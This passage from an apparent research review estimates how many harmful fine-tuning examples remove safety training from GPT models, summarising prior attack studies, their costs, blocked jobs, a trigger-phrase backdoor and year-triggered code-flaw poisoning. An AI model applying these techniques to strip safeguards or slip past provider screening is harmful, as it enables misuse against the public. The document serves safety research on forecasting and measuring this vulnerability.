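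log p* = (t − a − b₁ log N) / b₂

and so p* is proportional to N to the power −b₁/b₂. (If the score is a learned score, t is the chosen threshold minus the model's score before training.) The exponent does not depend on the threshold, nor on the base of the logarithm if both terms use the same one. It also does not depend on a, so an unknown baseline leaves it unchanged, although the cost itself cannot be calculated without a.

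Bowen and colleagues report b₁ but no usable value for b₂. Their main regression fits a separate constant for each poisoning rate, and the paper does not print those constants. A second regression uses log p, but the paper prints only its interaction term. The value of b₂ matters a great deal, as two invented values show for b₁ = 0.063.

| b₂ | Effect of doubling the harmful examples | Exponent of cost | Cost for a model ten times as large |
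| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | Score rises by 0.07 | −0.63 | 23% of the smaller model's |
| 0.20 | Score rises by 0.14 | −0.32 | 48% of the smaller model's |

When the score responds less to extra data, it takes more harmful examples to match a given advantage in score. If a 70-billion-parameter model needs 50 harmful examples in a dataset of 5,000 to reach a given score, a model ten times as large would need about 12 in the first case and 24 in the second. Both numbers are below 25, the smallest non-zero dose in the experiments, so both estimates also extrapolate the dose.

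The formula assumes that size and dose do not interact. This seems reasonable for harmful answers after five epochs, where Bowen and colleagues estimated an interaction of 0.003, which was far from significant. For political bias, the interaction was −0.064 and significant. Including an interaction b₃ changes the denominator to b₂ + b₃ log N, so the required dose no longer follows a power law.

Computation per example grows roughly in proportion to N, so the exponent for total computation is the exponent for examples plus one. With an exponent of −0.63 for examples, total computation grows as N to the power 0.37.

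### What a single run shows about cost

A closed model that scores above the threshold after training on n harmful examples has an acquisition cost of at most n, and one that scores below it has a cost of more than n. Both bounds assume that more harmful data never lowers the score. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) similarly bounds the cost of correcting unsafe models. It records each cost as an interval between the last checkpoint that missed the target and the first that met it, or as "right-censored" (known only to exceed the largest amount tried) if the model never met the target. A regression designed for intervals can use all of these results, whereas dropping the models that never met the target would make the average cost look too low.

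OpenAI's service returns versions of the model from the last three epochs, so one job can also bound the training time needed to reach the threshold. If the model is below the threshold after the third epoch and above it after the fourth, it needs between three and four passes through the data at that dose.

Whether a run can separate the forecasts depends on its dose. In the example above, one forecast is that the larger model needs 12 harmful examples to reach the threshold, another is that it needs 24, and a forecast of no size effect is that it needs 50. A run with 100 examples should pass the threshold under all three, so passing it supports none of them over the others. A run with 35 examples is much more useful, because a score above the threshold contradicts the forecast of no size effect and a score below it contradicts the other two.

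Runs with scores near the maximum have the same weakness. Suppose the dose is so high that open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters both score 0.95. A forecast that size helps and a forecast that it doesn't will both predict a score between 0.95 and 1 for the closed model, and sampling error will hide any difference between them. A very high score still counts against a forecast that the closed model will resist the training, but it cannot show how steep the trend is.

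A blocked job gives partial information at best. If screening rejects the data before training starts, nobody learns how the model would have responded. If it rejects the finished model, the provider's own tests presumably found harmful answers, which Bowen and colleagues take as a sign that the model had learned them. But outsiders don't know the threshold in those tests, and screening also stopped some jobs with no harmful examples in the data. Leaving blocked jobs out of the comparison could bias it, because the models that learned the most may be the most likely to be blocked.

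One run may also be a fluke. Canale trained Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes to stop agreeing with whatever view a user had stated, with three runs at every size except the largest, 72 billion parameters, which at first had one. That run met the target only at the largest number of examples tried, so the number needed seemed to rise steeply for the largest model. Two further runs at that size met the target after 128 to 256 examples, like the runs at 14 and 32 billion. The apparent rise came from one random seed (the number that sets the random choices in training). A single run on a closed model could mislead in the same way, and repeating it would be cheap given what the result might be used to argue.

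### What outsiders don't know about the model

OpenAI keeps its parameter counts secret, but *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) quotes an unconfirmed estimate that GPT-4o mini has about 8 billion parameters. Because the trend uses the logarithm of size, a moderate error in this estimate has a limited effect on the predicted score. If the true figure were 16 billion, the prediction would be 0.044 too low. If it were 80 billion, the prediction would be 0.145 too low, an error as large as the effect under test.

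Even a published parameter count could be ambiguous. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and Canale points out that their total and active counts can differ by a factor of ten or more. The trend was fitted to models that use all their parameters for every token, so it doesn't show which count to use for a mixture of experts. That choice alone could move the prediction by 0.145.

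Another difficulty is that OpenAI hides parts of its training recipe. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025) tried to match OpenAI's settings to its own open-weight runs and had to assume that OpenAI uses LoRA. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) did not attempt a match. It trained GPT-4.1 for one epoch on OpenAI's automatic settings, and trained two open models with LoRA at rank 32 on settings from earlier work. This is reasonable for testing whether an effect appears in both kinds of model, but less suitable for testing a slope, because a stronger or weaker recipe moves the closed model's score just as a different model size would.

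The service may also do more than train on the customer's file. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) describes a way of fine-tuning models to paraphrase text repeatedly until AI detectors classify it as human writing. It worked on open-weight Llama and Qwen models. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 nano on the same data through OpenAI's service, the model paraphrased coherently, but detectors still flagged its output as AI-written. They suspect that OpenAI adds other training, perhaps related to safety. If so, a dose of harmful data submitted to OpenAI would have less effect than the same dose in an open-weight run, and the closed model would look more resistant than it is. The evidence for added training is thin, since GPT-4.1 nano could have behaved differently for many other reasons.

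A forecaster could partly check the recipe by teaching the closed model and several open models a harmless habit with the same number of examples. If the closed model learned the habit unusually slowly, the forecaster would have reason to suspect a weak recipe. The check would not detect any added safety training that affects only harmful behaviour.

A model's name can also cover several snapshots, or dated versions, which may differ in safety training. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 (0613) and the 6 August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. The scores before and after fine-tuning have to come from the same snapshot, or the learned score will include the difference between versions. OpenAI could also change the fine-tuning service without changing the snapshot's name, so the date of the job is worth recording too.

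Safety training is the unknown most likely to break the trend, and there is some evidence that GPT models respond differently to fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that two open models gave more harmful answers after training on Dolly and Alpaca, two ordinary instruction datasets. GPT-4o mini gave fewer on average after the same training, although the estimates varied a lot between repeated measurements. Neither dataset was meant to be harmful, so the experiment does not test the forecast directly, but predicting from the open models would have given the wrong direction for GPT-4o mini's average change.

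### Capability as the horizontal axis

If the model's size is secret, the forecaster can place it by its scores on ordinary tests, which anyone with access to the model can measure. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) built a scale from the test scores of 77 open models in 21 families. They used principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying scores that account for most of the variation in a large table. The first such score, a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97 percent.

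Their method has two parts. Within a family f, the capability scores S of a model m rise in a straight line with the logarithm of its training computation C. Across all families, capability then predicts the error rate E on a harder task:

S(m) ≈ θ_f log C(m) + ν_f

σ⁻¹(E(m)) ≈ β · S(m) + α

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which keeps predicted error rates between 0 and 1. The constants θ_f and ν_f differ between families because some developers get more capability from the same computation. The constants in the second equation are the same for every family, so predicting a closed model's results requires only its test scores. Ruan and colleagues could therefore include GPT-4 without knowing its size. They left it out of the fit and used much weaker models to accurately predict its results on two sets of agent tasks, in which a model has to act over many steps.

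If a single line related capability to compliance after harmful fine-tuning in every model series, one GPT run could test the level of the trend as well as its slope. Dombrowski and colleagues' results make this doubtful. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B had almost the same score on the biology knowledge test (0.73 and 0.75), yet their compliance differed by 0.25. Biology knowledge is only one part of capability, but the compliance gap looks like a difference between series that a capability score would not remove.

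Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models, open and closed, on a single scale. They fitted the formula

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b and α_b sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark scores 50 percent on it. Not every model has to take every test, because the overlaps between tests link the models together.

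On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4o mini 1.66 and GPT-4o 1.77, while GPT-5 on its high setting scores 2.65. The three older models are too close together to test a slope well. In the Llama families, capability rises by 0.168 on average for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, so the 0.17 gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o is equivalent to less than a threefold increase in compute. Estimates for single Llama families range from 0.12 to 0.20, which would make the gap equivalent to about a twofold to fourfold increase.

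GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini are the most interesting pair because GPT-4 is presumably much larger, but the two have almost the same capability. GPT-4 should learn noticeably more than GPT-4o mini from the same harmful data if size drives the trend, and about the same amount if capability does. A clear difference would help decide between size and capability, though not conclusively, because the models also differ in age and safety training.

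Capability scores also have errors. Ho and colleagues found that models scored 0.12 higher on benchmarks whose results developers like to publish than on others. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is equal to most of the gap between the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Their GPT-4 score of 1.60 is for the March 2023 version, while the fine-tuned snapshot is from June. They also acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model that is strong at coding and weak at vision. The regression by Bowen and colleagues uses parameter counts, so someone would have to refit it with capability scores instead before using it to predict anything about GPT-4o.

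### Predicting the next size up

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) shows how to test such a forecast properly on open models. A safety probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and flags, for example, harmful requests. Wu and Wei asked whether results on small models predict how well a probe will work on a larger one. They trained probes on 20 models from five families, using between 32 and a million labelled examples. They measured each probe's error E, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 0 for a perfect probe.

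With plenty of labels, the error fell as a power of model size, E(N) = A × N^(−α). For one of the two types of probe they tested, it approached that floor as the number of labels D increased:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

On judging whether statements are true, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its floor, and the 72-billion model needed 240. That is a cost measured directly against size, with an exponent of about −0.5. (The labels train the probe and leave the model alone, so the figure does not carry over to fine-tuning.)

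Wu and Wei fitted the formulas to the three or more smallest models in a family, recorded a prediction of the error at the next size, and then measured that error. The prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72 percent of cases and within 0.05 in 97 percent. A straight line through the two largest models in the fit, which is roughly what someone would draw by eye, came within 0.02 in 54 percent of cases. Fitting to more sizes improved the predictions. In Qwen2.5, 7 of 12 predictions were within 0.02 when the fit used three sizes, and 10 of 12 when it used six.

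On several public datasets the probes were almost perfect with only 32 labels, which left no improvement to predict, so the researchers built six harder datasets.

All these predictions stayed within a single model family. Doubling a model's size multiplied the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 and by 0.93 in Ministral 3, and B ranged from 400 to 3,400, so Wu and Wei had to fit the constants separately for each family. They made predictions only for families with at least four sizes. The 24 models in the poisoning regression come from eight series, an average of three each, so most of those series are too short to test this way. Making such a prediction for a GPT model is even harder because nobody outside OpenAI knows the size of any model in its family.

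### When small models mislead

Canale gives a mathematical reason why even a good fit on small models can go wrong on large ones. The quantity in that paper is the "alignment burden", the effort needed to bring a model up to a safety target, which is roughly the opposite of an acquisition cost. But the argument applies to any cost that is a sum of power laws,

F(N) = Σ aᵣ N^(αᵣ), with every aᵣ positive.

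At any size, the exponent of the total is an average of the terms' exponents, weighted by each term's share of the total. As N grows, the terms with the highest exponents take up a larger share, so the average rises. Canale proves that it rises at a rate equal to the weighted variance of the exponents, which is zero only if they are all the same. A power law fitted to small models therefore has too low an exponent and predicts too low a total for every larger size.

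If the number of examples needed to corrupt a model falls with its size, a power law fitted to smaller models can make a larger one look easier to corrupt than it is. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model of size N needs 80 × N^(−0.6) examples to lose its refusals and another 20 × N^(−0.1) to learn the style of answer. The total falls from 100 examples at N = 1 to 36 at N = 10. A power law through those two points predicts 13 at N = 100, but the true total is about 18.

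The result assumes that the costs add together. If a model could instead acquire the behaviour in several separate ways, and the lowest-cost way set the cost, the curve would bend in the opposite direction and large models would be easier to corrupt than the fit predicted. Canale also notes that a fit to small models can overestimate the cost for large ones if parts of that cost level off or disappear at large sizes. Nobody seems to have measured which description fits harmful fine-tuning.

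Canale's own experiments fit the additive version. Across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the computation needed to correct risky stated attitudes, such as a wish for power, grew with an exponent of 0.48. Excluding models below 3 billion parameters raised the exponent to 0.71. The same exclusion raised the exponent for correcting false answers from −0.05 to 0.18. These comparisons were exploratory, and some of the rise may come from the smallest model, which lost general ability during training and usually failed to reach the target. They are still a good reason to report how the exponent changes with model size instead of giving a single exponent for all sizes.

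### Forecasts fixed in advance

No published study seems to have made a forecast from open-weight models and then fine-tuned a closed model to check it. Bowen and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same harmful datasets, but they used the GPT runs to test whether leading models were vulnerable at all, and did not use the regression to predict the GPT scores.

Ruan and colleagues come closest to such a test. They published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. Their GPT-4 prediction differed because GPT-4's results already existed when they made it. They predicted performance on tasks and, in one experiment, the benefit of prompting a model to reason step by step, but never the effect of further training.

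Fixing the forecast first matters more for a closed model than for an open one, because the parameter count is secret, and someone who chooses it after seeing the score can make almost any increase fit the trend. Suppose a GPT model scores 0.10 higher than an open 70-billion-parameter model at the same dose. That result fits the trend perfectly if the GPT model has about 340 billion parameters. An increase of 0.20 would fit perfectly if it has about 1.7 trillion.

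A useful forecast would therefore specify the snapshot, the assumed range of sizes or the capability score, the dose, the judge and the questions. It would also specify the number of runs, how to count blocked jobs, and which scores would count against the trend. One part of Canale's registered rule is worth copying. It treats a result as "undetermined" unless its whole interval falls on one side of a limit set beforehand. With 50 questions and an unknown baseline, most single runs of a GPT model would probably be undetermined.

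## The first safety-removal runs on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Within about four months of OpenAI opening its fine-tuning service in August 2023, three research teams had used it to remove safety training. They wanted to know whether this was possible, and Bowen and colleagues had not yet fitted a trend that the results could test. These are still the earliest measurements on closed models that can be compared with such a trend.

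### Ten harmful examples on GPT-3.5 Turbo

Qi and colleagues published first, in October 2023. They fine-tuned the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo (0613) and Llama 2 7B Chat, an open-weight model with safety training. Each dataset consisted of 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples, and each run lasted five epochs. The table shows the GPT-4 judge's average score, from 1 to 5, with the harmfulness rate (the share of answers scored 5) in brackets.

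| Harmful examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B Chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.13 (1.8%) | 1.06 (0.3%) |
| 10 | 4.75 (88.8%) | 3.58 (50.0%) |
| 50 | 4.71 (87.0%) | 4.52 (80.3%) |
| 100 | 4.82 (91.8%) | 4.54 (80.0%) |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20 and weakened its safety almost as much as fine-tuning on 100. The effect was slightly smaller with 50 examples than with ten, but the difference is small enough to be sampling error. With 100 examples, changing the number of epochs made little difference.

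Under this method, GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore needs at most ten examples to reach any threshold below 4.75. The minimum could be as low as one, but OpenAI didn't accept jobs with fewer than ten examples, and the scores from 10 to 100 examples are too close to the ceiling to show how steeply the curve rises below ten.

The high scores seem to reflect real compliance. Four members of the team rated 400 answers from original and fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the judge's. Souly and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.157 for a judge of this kind, but they were comparing rankings of whole jailbreaks, many of which produced vague or broken answers. Fine-tuned models mostly either refuse or comply outright, which is easier to grade. The raters were also checking their own team's judge and could see its scoring rules. GPT-3.5 Turbo kept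 most of its general ability. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored from 1 to 10, its score fell from 8.00 to 7.46 after training on the 100 harmful examples, still above the 6.86 of the largest Llama 2 chat model.

### The comparison with Llama 2

Ten examples only partly removed the Llama model's safety training. With a threshold of 4, the Llama model needs more than 10 examples and at most 50 to pass, while GPT-3.5 Turbo needs at most 10. If GPT-3.5 Turbo is the larger model, as most people assume, the difference is in the direction that Bowen and colleagues' trend predicts. With a threshold of 3, both models pass at ten examples, so the comparison gives no evidence about the effect of size.

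Even the result for the higher threshold is weak evidence, because it reverses on a second dataset in the same paper. That dataset also had ten examples, which trained the model to be obedient without being openly harmful. The table gives average scores on the 1-to-5 scale.

| Epochs | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B Chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 1.32 | 3.84 |
| 5 | 3.08 | 4.27 |
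| 10 | 4.67 | 4.15 |

In this table, the Llama model passes a threshold of 3 within three epochs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo takes three to five. A reader with only these results would conclude that GPT-3.5 Turbo was harder to corrupt.

The difference may come from the training recipe. Qi and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size for Llama, but OpenAI set both for GPT-3.5 Turbo and didn't disclose them. The Llama runs took 5 steps on ten examples and 50 steps on 100, so the Llama results in the first table differ in the amount of training as well as the number of examples. But a shortage of steps can't fully explain why Llama scored only 3.58 on ten harmful examples, since it scored 3.84 after three steps on the obedience data.

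OpenAI doesn't disclose its fine-tuning method, but this may matter less than it could have. When Qi and colleagues repeated the 100-example run on Llama with LoRA, using settings picked for that method, the score was 4.53, against 4.54 with full fine-tuning. Two other methods that train only a small number of weights scored 4.20 and 3.50. The LoRA result is some evidence that a trend fitted with LoRA would also hold for full fine-tuning, but it comes from one model trained on 100 examples, by which point the score had already levelled off.

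The ranking of the two models also depends on the test. After 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the higher harmfulness rate on Qi and colleagues' own questions, 91.8 percent against 80.0. They also used AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions, and counted an answer as harmful if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. On that test Llama had the higher rate, 95.6 percent against 85.0. The tests differ in both questions and scoring, so the cause of the reversal is uncertain. But a search for refusal phrases measures only whether the model refused, whereas a 5 from the GPT-4 judge requires an answer that fully does what the user asked. Llama may have become less likely to refuse than GPT-3.5 Turbo but given worse answers. If so, GPT-3.5 Turbo's higher rate on the first test would reflect greater ability.

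### Ordinary training data

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models for one epoch on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of ordinary instructions and answers, after removing safety-related examples.

| Dataset | GPT-3.5 Turbo before | After | Llama 2 7B Chat before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca (about 50,000 examples) | 1.29 | 2.47 | 1.05 | 1.79 |
| Dolly (14,624 examples) | 1.25 | 2.11 | 1.05 | 1.61 |

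Both models became less safe, but 50,000 ordinary examples did far less damage than ten harmful ones. Neither model reached a threshold of 3 on either dataset. (GPT-4o mini later moved in the opposite direction on average after training on the same two collections.)

GPT-3.5 Turbo lost more safety than Llama on both datasets, but this is weak evidence for an effect of size, because Llama's score varies widely with the training settings. Llama's scores in the table come from the officially recommended settings. With a higher learning rate and a batch size of 16 instead of 128, one epoch of Alpaca raised the same Llama model's score to 3.28. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of 2.47 falls in the middle of the range that Llama covers when only the settings change, and nobody outside OpenAI knows which settings produced it.

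Longer training on Alpaca made GPT-3.5 Turbo slightly safer again. Its harmfulness score fell from 2.47 after one epoch to 2.20 after three and 2.03 after five. Qi and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which a model adapts so closely to its training examples that it gets worse at other tasks, including answering harmful requests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* instead found that harmfulness rose or stayed level with more training in two small open models. When scores can fall with more training, a single run doesn't give a clean bound on the cost of removing safeguards, because a model that is below the threshold after five epochs may have been above it after one.

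The rest of the dataset also matters. When Qi and colleagues added examples of refusals to the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 4.82 to 4.03 with 10 refusals, 2.11 with 50 and 2.00 with 100. So 100 harmful examples are enough to pass a threshold of 3 on their own, but not when mixed with 50 refusals. Any estimate of how many harmful examples are needed must therefore specify the rest of the training data.

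### GPT-4 and 340 harmful examples

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) found in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* that GPT-4's safety training did not hold up better than that of weaker models, although GPT-4 was the most capable model available in 2023 and there was some reason to expect that it would. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They fine-tuned GPT-4 on 340 harmful examples and then gave it 59 new harmful prompts. One member of the team, who did not know which model had written which answer, labelled each answer fully harmful, partially harmful or not harmful. The first two labels counted as success.

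The original GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 4 of the 59 prompts, or 6.8 percent. The fine-tuned version gave harmful answers to 56, or 94.9 percent. With so few prompts, the 95 percent interval for the fine-tuned version runs from about 86 to 98 percent, but even the low end means that it had mostly stopped refusing.

The paper does not state the number of epochs, but its cost estimate suggests three. One pass through the 87,743-token dataset would cost $21.06 at the $0.24 per thousand tokens that Zhan and colleagues assumed for GPT-4, and they estimated $63.18 for the job, three times as much. At the GPT-4 price that OpenAI later listed, the job would cost about $24. Zhan and colleagues put the whole project at under $245, most of it to pay people to prepare the data.

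Fine-tuning hardly affected GPT-4's ordinary abilities.

| Benchmark | GPT-4 | GPT-4 fine-tuned | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 0.533 | 0.514 | 0.392 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.820 | 0.813 | 0.690 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 0.851 | 0.821 | 0.549 |

The largest loss is 0.03, far smaller than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Whoever fine-tunes GPT-4 therefore gets most of its ability, which matters for forecasts of danger as well as compliance.

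The 94.9 percent success rate applies to prompts drawn at random from the same pool as the training data. Zhan and colleagues also wrote 16 harder prompts on more dangerous subjects. The fine-tuned model answered 10 of them when asked directly and the other six only after several turns of conversation, an approach that did not work on the original GPT-4. Fine-tuning therefore removed refusals less reliably on requests unlike those in the training data, so anyone forecasting the success rate has to specify how closely the test prompts resemble the training data.

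The main run used 340 examples, but an appendix reports runs on random subsets of that dataset, the smallest about a tenth of its size. The models from all of these runs gave harmful answers nearly 100 percent of the time, so GPT-4 needed at most about 34 examples to reach that rate. The model trained on the smallest subset gave more partially harmful answers, which comply but also try to dissuade the user, so the number needed might be higher if only fully harmful answers counted.

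Even the smallest dataset in the appendix worked, so the runs give no lower bound on how many examples GPT-4 needs, just as Qi and colleagues' runs give none for GPT-3.5 Turbo. We can't tell which model needs more from the upper bounds of 34 for GPT-4 and 10 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The true numbers might be 5 for GPT-4 and 8 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, or 30 and 3. A direct comparison within one paper would have been better. Zhan and colleagues did fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on their data, but they report only its benchmark scores after fine-tuning, not its success rate on the harmful prompts.

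### GPT-4 after training on harmless data

The third study, *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023), came from FAR AI, a safety research organisation, in December. The researchers scored answers on the same 1-to-5 scale as Qi and colleagues. OpenAI blocked their GPT-4 jobs that used openly harmful data, so those jobs produced no scores. Zhan and colleagues had got harmful data accepted earlier, but OpenAI added protections after they reported their findings.

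GPT-4 fine-tuning jobs did finish when the data contained nothing harmful. In the main test, GPT-4's score rose from 1.07 to 4.6 after fine-tuning. According to the abstract, 100 benign examples or 15 harmful ones were enough to remove core safeguards from GPT-4. The figure of 15 must come from other experiments in the paper, since the openly harmful GPT-4 jobs in the main test never finished.

Pelrine and colleagues could fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmful data. The model's score rose from 4.33 to 4.84 with 10 examples and to 4.85 with 100. The paper doesn't give the number of epochs for these runs.

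GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of 4.33 before any fine-tuning is strangely high for a model with safety training. Two months earlier, Qi and colleagues had measured 1.13.

### Why the starting scores differ

Most of the gap comes from the test questions. In their main test, Pelrine and colleagues added the same text to every question. That text alone made the original GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with most requests, but it had almost no effect on the original GPT-4. The researchers also ran the questions without the added text.

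| Model | Text added | Nothing added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, original | 4.33 | 1.67 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 10 harmful examples | 4.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4, trained on harmless data | 4.6 | 1.22 |

Without the added text, GPT-3.5 Turbo's starting score is 1.67, which reduces the gap between the two studies from 3.20 points to 0.54. Other differences in the questions and instructions could easily account for the rest. Qi and colleagues' starting scores for GPT-3.5 Turbo range from 1.00 to 1.29, depending on the system prompt.

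GPT-4's score changes even more, from 4.6 with the added text to 1.22 on plain questions. The fine-tuned model had learned to comply when the text was present but still refused almost every plain question, so "removed the safety training" is accurate only for prompts with the added text. An attacker can add the text whenever it is useful, so 4.6 is the relevant score for judging the threat, while 1.22 is the one to compare with open models that researchers tested on plain questions.

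Qi and colleagues deliberately produced the same kind of split by training GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless a short trigger phrase followed them. The fine-tuned model scored 1.21 for harmfulness without the phrase and 3.84 with it.

The wording of the prompt also affects how much safety a model appears to lose after training on ordinary data. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) reports experiments that trained Llama 2 chat models on school mathematics problems and varied the prompt template, the fixed text around each question. Safety fell when the training and test templates were the same. The models often kept much of their safety, and still improved at mathematics, when the templates differed, especially if only the test template included a safety instruction. Qi and colleagues always tested with the system prompt they had used in training, which makes the before-and-after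 comparison fair but probably reveals more of the damage than a different prompt would.

### Comparing runs from different papers

Two of the three papers give three different figures for how many harmful examples GPT-3.5 Turbo needs to reach a threshold of 4 on the same scale. In Qi and colleagues' test, it needs at most ten. In Pelrine and colleagues' test with nothing added, it needs more than ten, because ten examples took the model only to 3.77. With the text added, it needs none, because the original model was already over the threshold.

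The training data may have differed between the two papers as well, but most of the spread comes from the wording of the test.

Subtracting the starting score does not make the results comparable across tests. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness score by 3.62 points in Qi and colleagues' test, and by 2.10 and 0.51 points in Pelrine and colleagues' two tests. The 0.51 increase is small because the model started at 4.33 on a scale that ends at 5, so its score could rise by at most 0.67.

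The choice of judge can change a result as much as the choice of questions. Qi and colleagues ran several automatic checks on the same answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo after fine-tuning it on 100 harmful examples. The GPT-4 judge gave 91.8 percent of the answers the top score for harmfulness, and a search for refusal phrases counted 90.9 percent as harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 10.3 percent and Google's Perspective API 1.8 percent, because both look mainly for toxic or explicit language and can miss politely worded instructions for fraud.

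Later work on open models found the same sensitivity. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on harmless tasks and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts from several benchmarks. Their conclusions about the effect of fine-tuning changed with the benchmark and the judge. One model, trained on multiple-choice science questions, answered the prompts with single letters, and a widely used safety classifier labelled many of those letters unsafe. The random seed also affected results in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, where five copies of one small Llama model that differed only in seed complied with 73 to 82 percent of harmful requests after four epochs on Dolly.

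Using the 2023 runs as test points therefore requires checking the models' scores before fine-tuning. If two papers report different scores for the same untouched model, their scores after fine-tuning are not comparable. Starting scores also matter when comparing models within a paper. In Pelrine and colleagues' main test, GPT-4 gained 3.53 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 0.51. This difference may not be an effect of model size, because GPT-4 started near the bottom of the scale and GPT-3.5 Turbo near the top, and the two models were trained on different data.

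## Poisoned-data runs on four GPT models and the jobs that were blocked

None of the 2023 studies reported how GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 answered harmful requests after the same training. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o the same three datasets that they used on the open-weight models: harmful answers, political bias and the code flaw. Their paper, *Data Poisoning in LLMs*, is an earlier version of the one behind the open-model trend.

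Bowen and colleagues used these runs to test whether leading models were vulnerable to poisoned data despite OpenAI's screening, and they left the runs out of the regression. Anyone who uses them as test points does so after the results are known.

### Sixty jobs

Each of the four models had 15 fine-tuning jobs, one for each combination of dataset and poisoning rate. The jobs used the same settings as those for the open-weight models, with five epochs and 5,000 examples, at most 100 of them harmful. The snapshots were from January 2024 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 for GPT-4, July 2024 for GPT-4o mini and August 2024 for GPT-4o. OpenAI blocked 15 of the 60 jobs, all on the two newest models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o.

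The paper shows the scores only in a graph and describes them in words.

| Dataset | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful answers | Moderate | Moderate | No score (blocked) | No score for any poisoned job (blocked) |
| Political bias | Significant | Near the maximum | No score (blocked) | Near the maximum |
| Code flaw | Not learned | Not learned | Moderate at the 2% rate | Not learned |

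According to an appendix, GPT-4 still refused 89.5 percent of harmful requests after five epochs with 25 harmful examples among the 5,000, and its StrongREJECT score was 0.05. For higher rates of harmful examples, the appendix gives only the difference between this GPT-4 and a copy that had jailbreak-tuning. At 75 harmful examples, the jailbreak-tuned copy refused 53 percentage points less often, so the ordinary copy must have refused at least 53 percent of the requests. Since a refusal scores 0 on StrongREJECT, the ordinary copy's average score was at most 0.47.

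| Harmful examples in 5,000 | GPT-4's refusal rate | GPT-4's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 89.5% | 0.05 |
| 50 | At least 45% | At most 0.55 |
| 75 | At least 53% | At most 0.47 |
| 100 | At least 37% | At most 0.63 |

GPT-4 therefore seems to need more than 75 harmful examples in this mixture to reach the threshold of 0.5, although one run with 50 test questions is too little evidence to be sure. Zhan and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave harmful answers to about 95 percent of their test prompts after training on 340 harmful examples. The two results are hard to compare because their dataset contained only harmful examples and they also counted partially harmful answers as successes.

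The political-bias score needs some explanation, because two of the models came close to its maximum. A judge model rates each answer from 1 to 5 for how favourable it is to Joe Biden, how specific it is and how persuasive it is. The score is

(3 − favourable) × (specific + persuasive) / 20

and runs from −1 to 1. (The paper prints the first bracket the other way round, but its description of the scale makes the intended direction clear.) An extremely hostile answer rated 4 for both specificity and persuasiveness scores 2 × 8 / 20, or 0.8. An equally hostile answer rated 3 for both scores 0.6. A model that writes better can thus score higher without being any more biased, the same problem that StrongREJECT has with harmful answers.

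The code results seem reassuring. Three of the four models kept writing safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2025, even after training on 100 examples with the flaw. GPT-4o mini was the exception, and it learned a moderate amount of the behaviour only at the highest poisoning rate. Bowen and colleagues used a simple text search to find and remove the flaw before a judge model rated the quality of the code, so that the flaw would not lower the rating.

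### How OpenAI screened the jobs

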